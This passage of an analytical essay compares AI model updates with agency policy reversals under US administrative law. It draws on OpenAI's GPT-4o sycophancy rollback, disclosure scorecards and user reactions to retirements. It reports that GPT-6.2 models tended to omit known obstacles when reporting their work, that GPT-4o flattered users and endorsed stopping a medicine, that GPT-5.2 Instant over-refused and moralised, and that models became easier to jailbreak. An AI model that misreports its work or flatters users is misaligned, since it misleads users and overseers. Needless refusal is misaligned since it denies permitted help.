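OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts because the results were favourable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

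OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, which was faster than retraining but only a partial remedy. It began a rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Chat users had the old version back within a week.

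OpenAI decided to change the model's personality, reward users' approval and release the update despite its testers' doubts, but it didn't decide to make the model sycophantic. As with Arkansas's care algorithm, neither "deliberate" nor "accidental" fits, because the developer intended the update but not its most important effect.

In such cases, the courts' question about whether an agency examined the relevant data is more useful than their question about awareness, because the answer doesn't depend on what the agency intended. OpenAI had discussed a particular risk and then released a model without measuring that risk. A court reviewing an agency that had done the same could fault its process even if the court accepted that nobody wanted the outcome.

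The update also breached OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. As in Colorado, there was a written rule to return to, so OpenAI couldn't use the FDA's defence in *Wages* that it had never adopted a position.

The update was also deliberate. OpenAI didn't draw attention to it because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes included too little detail about what had changed. Nothing in its account suggests that it was hiding sycophancy it knew about, but users still had no warning that an assistant they consulted about personal decisions had become more likely to agree with them. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

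In its first account, published earlier in the same week as the longer one of May 2, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Only the longer account mentions the testers' doubts, the decision to launch despite them and the failure to announce the update. Someone who read only the first would have blamed one badly chosen training signal, when the company's review process had also failed.

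### More errors in exchange for shorter answers

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that people on ChatGPT's free and Go plans use, as do people who haven't signed in. The new version gives shorter answers with less flattering language. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that OpenAI published a safety report on the same day. According to that report, the new version makes more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of the company's measures. Its scores on health questions also fell:

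| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The largest drop was 4.4 points, on the harder questions in HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of health questions. The MentalHealthBench score dropped 3 points, and Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the two samples were independent, the 95 percent interval for that drop is roughly 0.4 to 5.7 points. The score probably did fall, but the fall could have been trivial or fairly large.

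The size of the increase in factual errors is harder to judge because OpenAI showed it only in a chart and gave no figures in the text. Infobae also reports criticism from Mixed, a specialist AI site, that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery. Readers could therefore see exact figures for several of the drawbacks but could not check the main benefit.

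Whether the update made Luna worse depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The October 29 version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model OpenAI introduced in August. OpenAI reported at the time that, in an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62 percent less often than the older GPT-5.5 Instant. Someone who had used ChatGPT since the spring was therefore probably getting more accurate answers than at first, although a user who started in early October was getting less accurate ones after three weeks.

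OpenAI knew about the side effects before or at release. It may not have wanted more errors, but it measured them and went ahead, so it accepted them. OpenAI did much better on awareness with Luna than it had with GPT-4o. *Fox* also requires good reasons, and Infobae reports no explanation of why shorter answers were worth more mistakes. Perhaps free users prefer quick replies or short answers are cheaper to produce, but such guesses wouldn't count under *Chenery*.

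A person who asks what to do about a rash doesn't specify how much detail they want, so the model has to infer it. When OpenAI shortens the default answer, it also changes how much detail the model treats as enough for such questions, even if nobody at the company considered them.

### Reversals that users asked for

Several of OpenAI's other updates look more like ordinary changes of policy. After the trouble with GPT-4o, users complained that GPT-5 was too cold. OpenAI made it warmer, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model would say things like "good question" more often. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. The company had evidently learned to look for the side effect it missed in April 2025, but its claim holds only if praising a user's question doesn't count as flattery.

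OpenAI also changed its approach to refusals because users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes declined questions it could have answered safely, or lectured them. The company says that its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, makes far fewer unnecessary refusals and gives fewer moralising introductions. Both versions needed a threshold for which questions were safe to answer, and OpenAI deliberately changed it. An agency that loosened its approach to permits after complaints from applicants would be doing something similar.

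In each case the company identified the old behaviour, said what was wrong with it and described the replacement. These cases are strong counterexamples to the idea that updates change readings only by accident. They also show that a private company, in place of an election, can offer evidence that its users wanted the change. That evidence is limited because the people who complain may not be typical. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also shows that users can approve of an update in a brief test even when it is bad for them.

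### Announcements that users may miss

A company can announce a change and still leave many users uninformed. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the previous one in its coding tool, Codex, and in a product called ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) calls the new version "August" and the previous one "July". Users who knew only the name GPT-5.6 Sol could get different results in ChatGPT and Codex without knowing that the name now covered two models.

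Developers may also publish evidence about a change after making it. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress. The company says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. But it published its baseline safety evaluations, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on October 27, so people used the new version for more than three weeks before they could see them. With Luna a year later, OpenAI published its safety report on the day of the update.

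Information about a single model may also be scattered across several documents. In the newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanied those models. According to the card, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI doesn't mention this in its guidance for developers on using GPT-6.2, although the sample prompts there do ask the model to check its work. A developer who read only the guidance would miss a warning that matters a great deal when the models carry out tasks unattended.

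In another case from the card, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed which high-risk requests the two models refuse after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). The regression was presumably unintended, but OpenAI deliberately made the refusals stricter in response. A customer who noticed only that the model now declined a request would therefore be seeing the result of a policy choice.

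In 2025, OpenAI promised to explain limitations alongside every update, but it hasn't always done so. According to an entry for October 16, 2026 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Pro now responds faster, uses tools better and can put several agents to work in parallel. The entry lists no limitations. There may have been none worth mentioning, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI left some out. One entry is weak evidence of the company's general practice, which systematic audits of changelogs can measure better.

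### Asking the model why it changed

A customer who suspects an update would learn very little by asking the assistant whether it has changed and why. A new version doesn't normally have a record of how the old one handled the same messages, and it can't recall its training as a person might remember a decision. Unless the developer has supplied that information, the model can only produce a plausible explanation.

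The wording of the customer's question can also shape the answer. If the manager writes, "Are you ignoring my caretaker on purpose?", a model with the fault that GPT-4o had in April 2025 may confirm the suspicion because the manager seems to hold it. Another model might deny it because it tends to answer "no" however the question is worded, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Huang's tests. Either answer would reflect the model's habit of answering that way, so neither would be good evidence of a motive.

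A model's reports about its recent work deserve somewhat more weight, because the relevant messages and actions may still be in its context. But OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 is a reason for caution. An assistant that couldn't reach the manager's mailbox might report that it had dealt with the caretaker's message without mentioning the failed delivery. The office would do better to check the mailbox logs.

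A customer would need behavioural evidence to support a claim that a model was deliberately working badly. The customer could show that the model can do the task when asked in another way, that its failures follow a pattern ordinary errors wouldn't explain, and that an earlier version didn't fail in the same cases. A developer's statement that it didn't intend this would be relevant to the developer's motives, but it couldn't rule out a side effect of training, which the developer may not know about.

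### Changes that no company reports

Developers' published accounts are a skewed sample of changes in model behaviour. Companies have good reason to describe improvements they planned but little reason to disclose restrictions they wanted to hide, and they can't report side effects they haven't noticed. So both accidental changes and hidden deliberate ones would seem rare in these accounts even if they were common.

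The sycophancy update became public partly because its effects were easy to see. According to Infobae, users shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and one person said on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who might notice this behaviour. If an update slightly raised the threshold for marking messages "urgent", users would have no comparable screenshots to share. Each office would see a few missed messages, and most would probably blame the sender, the wording or bad luck.

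OpenAI's accounts therefore can't show whether updates usually change readings by accident. They do show that a developer can change a reading on purpose, as with GPT-4.1, and that a deliberate update can have effects the developer didn't want, as with GPT-4o. They are least informative about small changes to particular instructions, because companies mostly report on broad qualities such as accuracy, tone and safety. None of OpenAI's accounts includes borderline cases that the old and new versions decided differently.

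General warnings, such as Anthropic's about "minor differences", don't fill this gap, because they apply equally to a planned restriction and an unnoticed fault.

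## What the public record says about updates

OpenAI decided for itself what to publish about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Luna. If someone challenges a federal agency's decision in court, however, the agency has to produce a record of the material it considered and defend the decision on the reasons it gave at the time.

### What an agency's record contains

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. In 2013, it recommended what agencies should keep in the record when they make rules after public notice and comment. The record should include the published notices, the public's comments, transcripts or recordings of any oral presentations, reports from advisory committees, and anything else the agency considered. An agency has "considered" a document if someone with substantive responsibility for the rule reviewed it to judge whether it might matter.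 Officials shouldn't leave a document out because they disagreed with it.

By that standard, the record would include the doubts that expert testers raised before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, although the company overruled them. The public might still never see those doubts, because agencies can withhold privileged material, including internal advice that officials gave before the decision. ACUS found that some agencies don't identify what they have withheld.

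An official certifies the record and gives the court an index of its contents. Judges normally presume that the agency compiled it properly, but they may require more material if someone credibly alleges that something is missing. ACUS limited this advice to rulemaking, so the record behind a guidance document or an individual ruling may well be thinner.

### Why courts ignore later reasons

The rule that an agency must stand by its original reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. Instead, it approved a plan that gave them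 only what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established.

The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The Commission also defended the order by arguing that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control the timing of a reorganisation and can trade around it. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have adopted a rule on that ground, but it hadn't. If judges upheld the order for this new reason, they would be making a policy decision that Congress had left to the Commission.

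Courts are more forgiving of other institutions than of agencies. An appeals court will uphold a lower court's correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, thought the rule achieved little. He wrote that the Court could make the Commission "use more words", but he doubted that the extra words would make its purpose clearer.

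The rule would be useful for AI updates because it is easy to come up with a plausible purpose afterwards. Suppose the office complains that its assistant now ignores the caretaker, and the provider replies that it wanted to reduce false alarms. Without a note from before the release, the office can't tell whether anyone had that aim at the time or the provider made it up after the complaint.

But an agency can also give a false reason when it makes a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found that the evidence supported his choice, since asking the question would reduce the number of people whose citizenship officials had to estimate.

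The Supreme Court nevertheless sent the decision back, because the Secretary's explanation didn't match what had happened. The evidence, which included more than 12,000 pages of internal material, showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office. His policy director didn't know why the Secretary wanted it, and thought his job was to "find the best rationale". Staff approached two other offices before the Secretary contacted the Attorney General himself. The Court concluded that the stated reason was apparently contrived, and that accepting it would defeat the purpose of asking agencies for reasons.

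### What providers disclose

An AI provider's customers mostly depend on what the company chooses to publish. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, assesses that public record using 29 questions about each of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The questions cover version names, changelogs, model retirement, safety evaluations and whether outsiders can repeat a test.

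The providers scored 16.4 out of 37 points on average, or 44.4 percent. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23. These totals combine matters of very different importance, since a provider earns credit for a machine-readable changelog as well as for naming the exact model it evaluated. The individual answers are more informative:

| What the provider publishes or allows | Providers |
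|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Changes in the behaviour of particular models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the evaluated model is the one served | 0 of 9 |

The fourth row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall give the figure as four in their text and three in the score printed beside it. Either way, most providers keep a changelog, but fewer than half use it to document changes in behaviour.

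Providers record launches and prices much more reliably. On August 7, 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two levels of access for approved cybersecurity workers, covering two model names that end in "latest" and are probably aliases. The model behind an alias can change often. DeepSeek's release notes document ten releases under "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. A customer could learn from the notes when the model had changed, but would need more detail to know whether it now treated "urgent" differently.

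The zero in the last row is the most important result for anyone who relies on safety reports. OpenAI's API offered a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but its report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" and doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI evaluated. Anthropic was more specific, stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But for some dangerous capabilities it reported the highest score among several internal versions, and customers still had to trust that the API was serving the model Anthropic had tested.

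Abraham and Bucknall argue that providers could close much of this gap with existing technology. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies they also assessed, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who notes the code can later check that the deployment is identical, if Replicate reports the code honestly. Of the seven, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts can also add their own filters, as Microsoft's Azure does by default with OpenAI's models. A customer may therefore need a record from the host as well as from the developer.

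One author scored all the providers. The other later checked whether the evidence justified each score but didn't rescore the providers, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The zeros are more reliable than the totals because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples wherever every provider had failed. They caution that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct. Meta, for instance, restricted access to its API during part of the study, which made some of its practices hard to check.

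The scorecard also can't show how complete the changelogs are. A provider might document one change in behaviour and miss many others, whereas an agency has to certify its own file. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring the share of deployed versions that lack a changelog entry, which would require someone to monitor the services continuously. They had to use the Internet Archive to recover earlier versions of some documentation.

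### How much notice customers get

Facchini reviewed what OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Together AI promise before they retire or replace a model. Together AI hosted the DeepSeek models in Facchini's bias tests, and the review also covered DeepSeek's public documents. For established models, OpenAI and Mistral stated a minimum of six months' notice, Anthropic 60 days and Together AI two to three weeks. Google stated no minimum for its stable models.

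In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the company gave about three months' notice instead of the six it had promised. Mistral announced on February 27, 2026 that it would retire a version of Mistral Large, and did so on May 31. OpenAI announced on October 14 that it would shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's policy permits a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it didn't say that either applied. Two cases are too few to show how often companies give less notice than they promised, but they show that a customer can't treat six months as guaranteed.

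The companies make these promises in documentation that they can edit at any time. Facchini found no clause in the standard contracts that guarantees a particular model will remain stable or requires the company to announce a change to it. Every company reserved the right to change or discontinue its service. OpenAI's customers may end the contract if the company materially reduces what the service can do, while Google may discontinue an API at any time without liability. Large customers may negotiate better terms. An office on a standard contract can leave, but it can't require the company to keep the old treatment of "urgent".

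Retirement notices also do little for customers whose model stays available but behaves differently. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output, but Facchini found no dates for these changes. Anthropic did date one such change. It redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, with the same weights and a new safety filter, so a customer who saw more refusals that week could have checked the filter as a possible cause.

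Facchini coded all 43 relevant passages with help from a language model but no second coder, and relied on the documents as they stood on October 29, 2026. Readers can easily check the dates and notice periods, but how to classify vaguer promises is more open to dispute.

### Revisions to behaviour documents

Some developers also publish the principles they want their models to follow. A dated revision to those principles could show that a developer knowingly changed its position.

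OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI has archived every released version since February 12, 2025. Its record is good on this point because readers can compare the wording of any two versions without relying on the company's summary of the changes.

The summaries are much less complete. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of August 18, 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false or unsupported premises. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance for older models that didn't reason before answering. It also made "a few other small changes", which the entry doesn't list.

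OpenAI gives a reason for one of these revisions by describing the deleted guidance as outdated. For the principles on teenagers, it refers readers to a separate post. The entry does not explain why the company changed its guidance on false premises or what had gone wrong under the old wording. Under *Fox*, the entry would show that OpenAI was aware of that change, but not that it had good reasons for it.

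OpenAI reported that, for an earlier version, it asked about 1,000 people to review model behaviour and proposed rules, and that what it learned "directly informed some modifications". Public input can be a reason for a revision, but to judge that reason, readers would need to know which comments led to which changes.

The August entry also doesn't name the first model that would follow the new text. OpenAI may have already trained a model on the revised principles, or it may have meant to apply them later. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements, lists another revision on October 29, 2026, the day OpenAI released the new version of GPT-6 Luna. The shared date isn't enough to tell whether that version follows the October text, the August text or a mixture of the two.

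Developers leave the same gap in their policies on what customers may do. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that tied its content policy to particular model versions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply theirs to the whole service.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a document comparable to OpenAI's Model Spec. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the constitution's wording alone can't settle how Claude will treat a particular case. A complete history of either company's document would record changes in the text, but not changes in how a model applies it.

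OpenAI already publishes sample prompts for testing models against the Model Spec. If it included borderline cases and published each new model version's answers beside the old version's, readers could directly see some changes in how the model interprets the Spec.

### Purpose, effect and cause

When customers ask why an update happened, they may want to know its purpose, its effect or the cause of that effect. A provider could record all three. For the office's assistant, the provider might record that it retrained the model to write shorter summaries and that, in a test of 400 messages, the new version missed 48 emergencies that the old one had forwarded. It might also explain how training on summaries had changed the way the model handled email.

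The developer can nearly always state the purpose of an update, because somebody proposed the work and somebody approved the release. The purpose is still knowable if different teams had different aims for the update, or if the company prefers not to admit that it wanted to save money.

A developer can report an update's effects only as far as it has tested both versions, and Kaplan's experiments show how much the settings can matter. An honest entry would therefore not claim that everything outside the test stayed the same.

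The cause is much harder to establish, and OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-4o became sycophantic was only tentative. A developer can test such an explanation by retraining the model without one ingredient to see whether the effect disappears. That is expensive for a large model, and several ingredients may produce the effect only in combination. Even a successful test may show which ingredient mattered but not how it changed the model's treatment of "urgent".

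Courts reviewing an agency's decision ordinarily avoid inquiring into what the Supreme Court calls "the mental processes of administrative decisionmakers". The agency must give a justification that connects the evidence to the decision, but it doesn't have to explain the psychology of its officials. A developer that can't explain how training produced a change therefore isn't falling short of a standard that courts ordinarily apply to agencies.

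The FCC's reasons for no longer tolerating isolated swear words were about swear words, but the provider's reason for retraining the assistant concerns summaries, so it can't justify the new treatment of emergencies. The provider can still justify its decision to release the model once it knows about the side effect, or to keep it in service if it finds out later. It might give reasons that others can examine, such as that the summaries are worth the missed messages, that most users don't forward email, or that customers can avoid the problem by rewriting their instructions.

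*Chenery* suggests how to handle a side effect that the provider discovers after release. The provider shouldn't claim it had reasons for an effect it didn't know about. It should record when it learned of the problem, then decide whether to keep the new behaviour, correct it or warn users, and give its reasons.

### When agencies leave out their real reasons

Developers could fairly object that agencies don't always explain themselves fully. The Supreme Court said in the census case that agencies routinely base policy decisions partly on unstated reasons, such as politics, public relations and relations with interest groups. A court can't reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had others. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for himself and two colleagues, pointed out that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's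 sincerity. He feared an "endless morass of discovery" if challengers could use accusations of pretext to obtain more documents.

An agency's lawyers can also choose the reason that is easiest to defend, and the agency can withhold internal advice that would reveal a different one. Most agency decisions receive far less scrutiny than the census question did. It would therefore be a mistake to compare developers' actual release notes with the explanations a perfectly candid agency would give.

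An incomplete reason can still constrain an agency. The Commission lost in *Chenery* because the legal principles it cited didn't support its order, whatever its members privately thought. The Secretary of Commerce lost because a court could compare his explanation with the department's files. But a provider's customers can seldom send a poorly explained update back to the provider or inspect its internal documents.

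Customers can sometimes test a provider's claims about an update's effects without knowing its motives. If a provider says that an update doesn't change how its model handles email, an office that uses the model for email can compare the two versions itself, as long as the old one remains available and the contract allows the test. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting such tests, but only Cohere clearly does. Its terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead restrict competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think those clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The clauses probably pose little risk to an office that checks its own email assistant. They pose more risk to a research group that publishes comparisons of several companies' models, although such a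 group could give many customers evidence that they lack the resources to collect themselves.

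## How many people an update reaches, and what they rely on

One published comparison of two model versions can help thousands of customers because they all use the same model, but one update can also cause trouble for all of them at once. Federal agencies also make rules for millions of people, so the number affected does not clearly separate AI updates from agency reversals. The passive-restraint rule in *State Farm*, for example, would have applied to every new car. The number of people may therefore matter less than how suddenly a change reaches them and what can soften it on the way.

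### 1.2 million mistakes a week

Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said on November 2, 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). That is more than three times the population of the United States.

Suppose each of these people gives ChatGPT one instruction a week that an update might affect. If the new version misreads 0.1 percent of the instructions that the old one handled correctly, the update causes

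1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000 new mistakes a week.

The 0.1 percent is only an illustration. Many of the mistakes might be trivial, and the same update might correct two million others. But a rate this low would be very hard to notice. An office that sends its assistant 400 messages would have about a two-in-three chance of getting no new mistakes.

The provider might also miss a small change in the model's behavior. Suppose the old version misreads 2 percent of instructions and the new one misreads 2.1 percent. If staff checked 10,000 random conversations from each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points, four times the actual change. To bring the margin down to 0.1 points, they would have to check more than 150,000 conversations from each version. Deliberately testing borderline cases would take much less work, but the provider would need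 to guess which cases to test.

### Sudden changes and gradual ones

People often have time to prepare for a new agency rule. Bridgens notes in *Demystifying Reliance Interests in Judicial Review of Regulatory Change* that regulators adopted the passive-restraint rule in 1977 but applied it only to cars built after 1982. An agency can also hold back on enforcement, as the FCC did when it announced its stricter reading without penalising NBC. Courts may disagree about whether a change can stand. In 2021, a federal appeals court stopped the Department of Homeland Security from ending an immigration policy, partly because the department had ignored Texas's reliance on it. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2022.

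A model update can reach people much faster than an agency reversal. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone on ChatGPT's free and Go plans within a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. No court or regulator had to approve the change, and users had no equivalent of a lawsuit that might have suspended it while they challenged it.

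However, providers can create their own intermediate stages. If OpenAI gave an update to 1 percent of users for the first week, the example above would produce 12,000 mistakes that week instead of 1.2 million. A provider can also reverse a change faster than an agency normally can. OpenAI began to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o four days after launch. At 1.2 million mistakes a week, nearly 700,000 mistakes would still occur in four days.

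Organisations get more of this protection than individuals do. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until April 3 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up with the customer's own standing instructions. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also offers large workspaces temporary access to some older models if their "workflows rely on a previous model". Developers who use the API can choose a fixed snapshot. But most people use ChatGPT without paying. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and just over 100 million paying customers in December 2026, including business seats.

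Users can also switch to a rival. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, Google's Gemini app had a billion monthly users in August 2026 and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in late 2025, though these monthly figures can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly ones. Some people seem to leave or stay away when they dislike a change. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report in The Information that ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after users objected to GPT-5 and competition increased. Its weekly audience still grew from 800 million that October to more than 900 million in February, so OpenAI didn't lose its market over the objections, which concerned a change that everyone could see.

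### When many organisations make the same mistake

An update can also make unrelated organisations fail at the same time if they use the same model. Suppose 1,000 offices each face a 1 percent chance that this month's update will make their assistant ignore warnings of danger. If they all use unrelated assistants, about 10 offices will have the problem, give or take 3. If they all use the same model in the same way, there is a 99 percent chance that none will have it and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will, so the average is still 10.

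Real offices fall somewhere in between. For N offices that each face a risk p, the variance in the number affected is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two offices' failures. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3 offices. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32.

Correlated errors are especially harmful because they can make people's backups fail too. If the office's AI assistant overlooks the caretaker's message about the fuse box, the caretaker might write to the landlord, the electrician and the insurer. But if they all use the same model as the office, it could overlook his message each time for the same reason.

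The conditions for such failures exist. According to CTV News, OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses. Guo's tests suggest how a shared update could affect them. If a conference's reviewers had all followed Claude Opus, the conference would have become far harsher without changing its policy. Using several providers wouldn't always help, since every model in Facchini's investment tests gave more money to founders from elite universities.

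But organisations write different instructions and update at different times, and the models that He and colleagues tested often disagreed about the same rule. These differences make failures less correlated across organisations. None of these studies measured how often organisations fail together after an update, so the size of the risk is unknown.

Agencies can also cause correlated errors, as when Colorado's benefits software applied incorrect rules statewide. But those errors all concerned public benefits, so officials and claimants' lawyers knew where to look for them. An update to a general-purpose model could affect email sorting, paper reviewing and investment decisions in the same week. Updates differ from agency reversals more clearly in this breadth, and in the provider's sole control over whether there are intermediate stages, than in the number of users.

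### Replika after February 2023

The best evidence of what people lose in an update comes from Replika, an AI companion app. Roughly half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

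De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treated the removal as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare behaviour before and after. They collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and used a language model to classify the posts by mood. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Because people were posting more overall, the proportions are more informative. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023. The reaction was therefore probably not seasonal, nor one that any update would have caused.

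The evidence that the change harmed people's mental health is weaker. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a statistically significant rise in posts about mental health, from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. If those percentages refer to the same set of posts, there were about 4 such posts before the change and 63 after it. That is a large relative increase, but the full set of posts came from 3,784 people, and Replika had about 2.5 million active users.

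De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, so Replika stood out for the grief they expected rather than for ordinary disappointment. These users came from Replika's official forums and were probably more devoted than most.

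Replika changed its policy deliberately, as the FCC did. The company had a serious reason, but users were reportedly unsure why their companions had changed or how long the change would last.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option for paying customers. In January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In the same notice, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT fifteen days later, on February 13. Its reasons were that newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to customise their style, and that only 0.1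 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI doesn't define which users it counted in that 0.1 percent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI counted all of them, 0.1 percent would be about 900,000 people, or nearly 2 percent of its 50 million individual subscribers. The true number was probably lower, because ChatGPT has fewer daily users than weekly ones. However, the share may understate how many people wanted GPT-4o. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user's complaint that the option to use older models was "buried in settings". From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

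According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs that used a retired model moved automatically to the closest newer one. Their owners' instructions stayed the same, but a different model now interpreted them.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X tagged #keep4o from the first nine days of the protest over the loss of GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

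For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights or fair treatment, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

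These posts can't show how common the losses were. Lai's came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Complaints about an update also exclude any harm that people don't trace to it. Measuring the rate would require a random sample of people who had used the old model, including those who never posted.

A complaint also doesn't prove that the new model was worse. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes that they were less empathetic. It interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. That description fits many of the posts, but not those from people who had built their work around the model.

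### Developers with broken prompts

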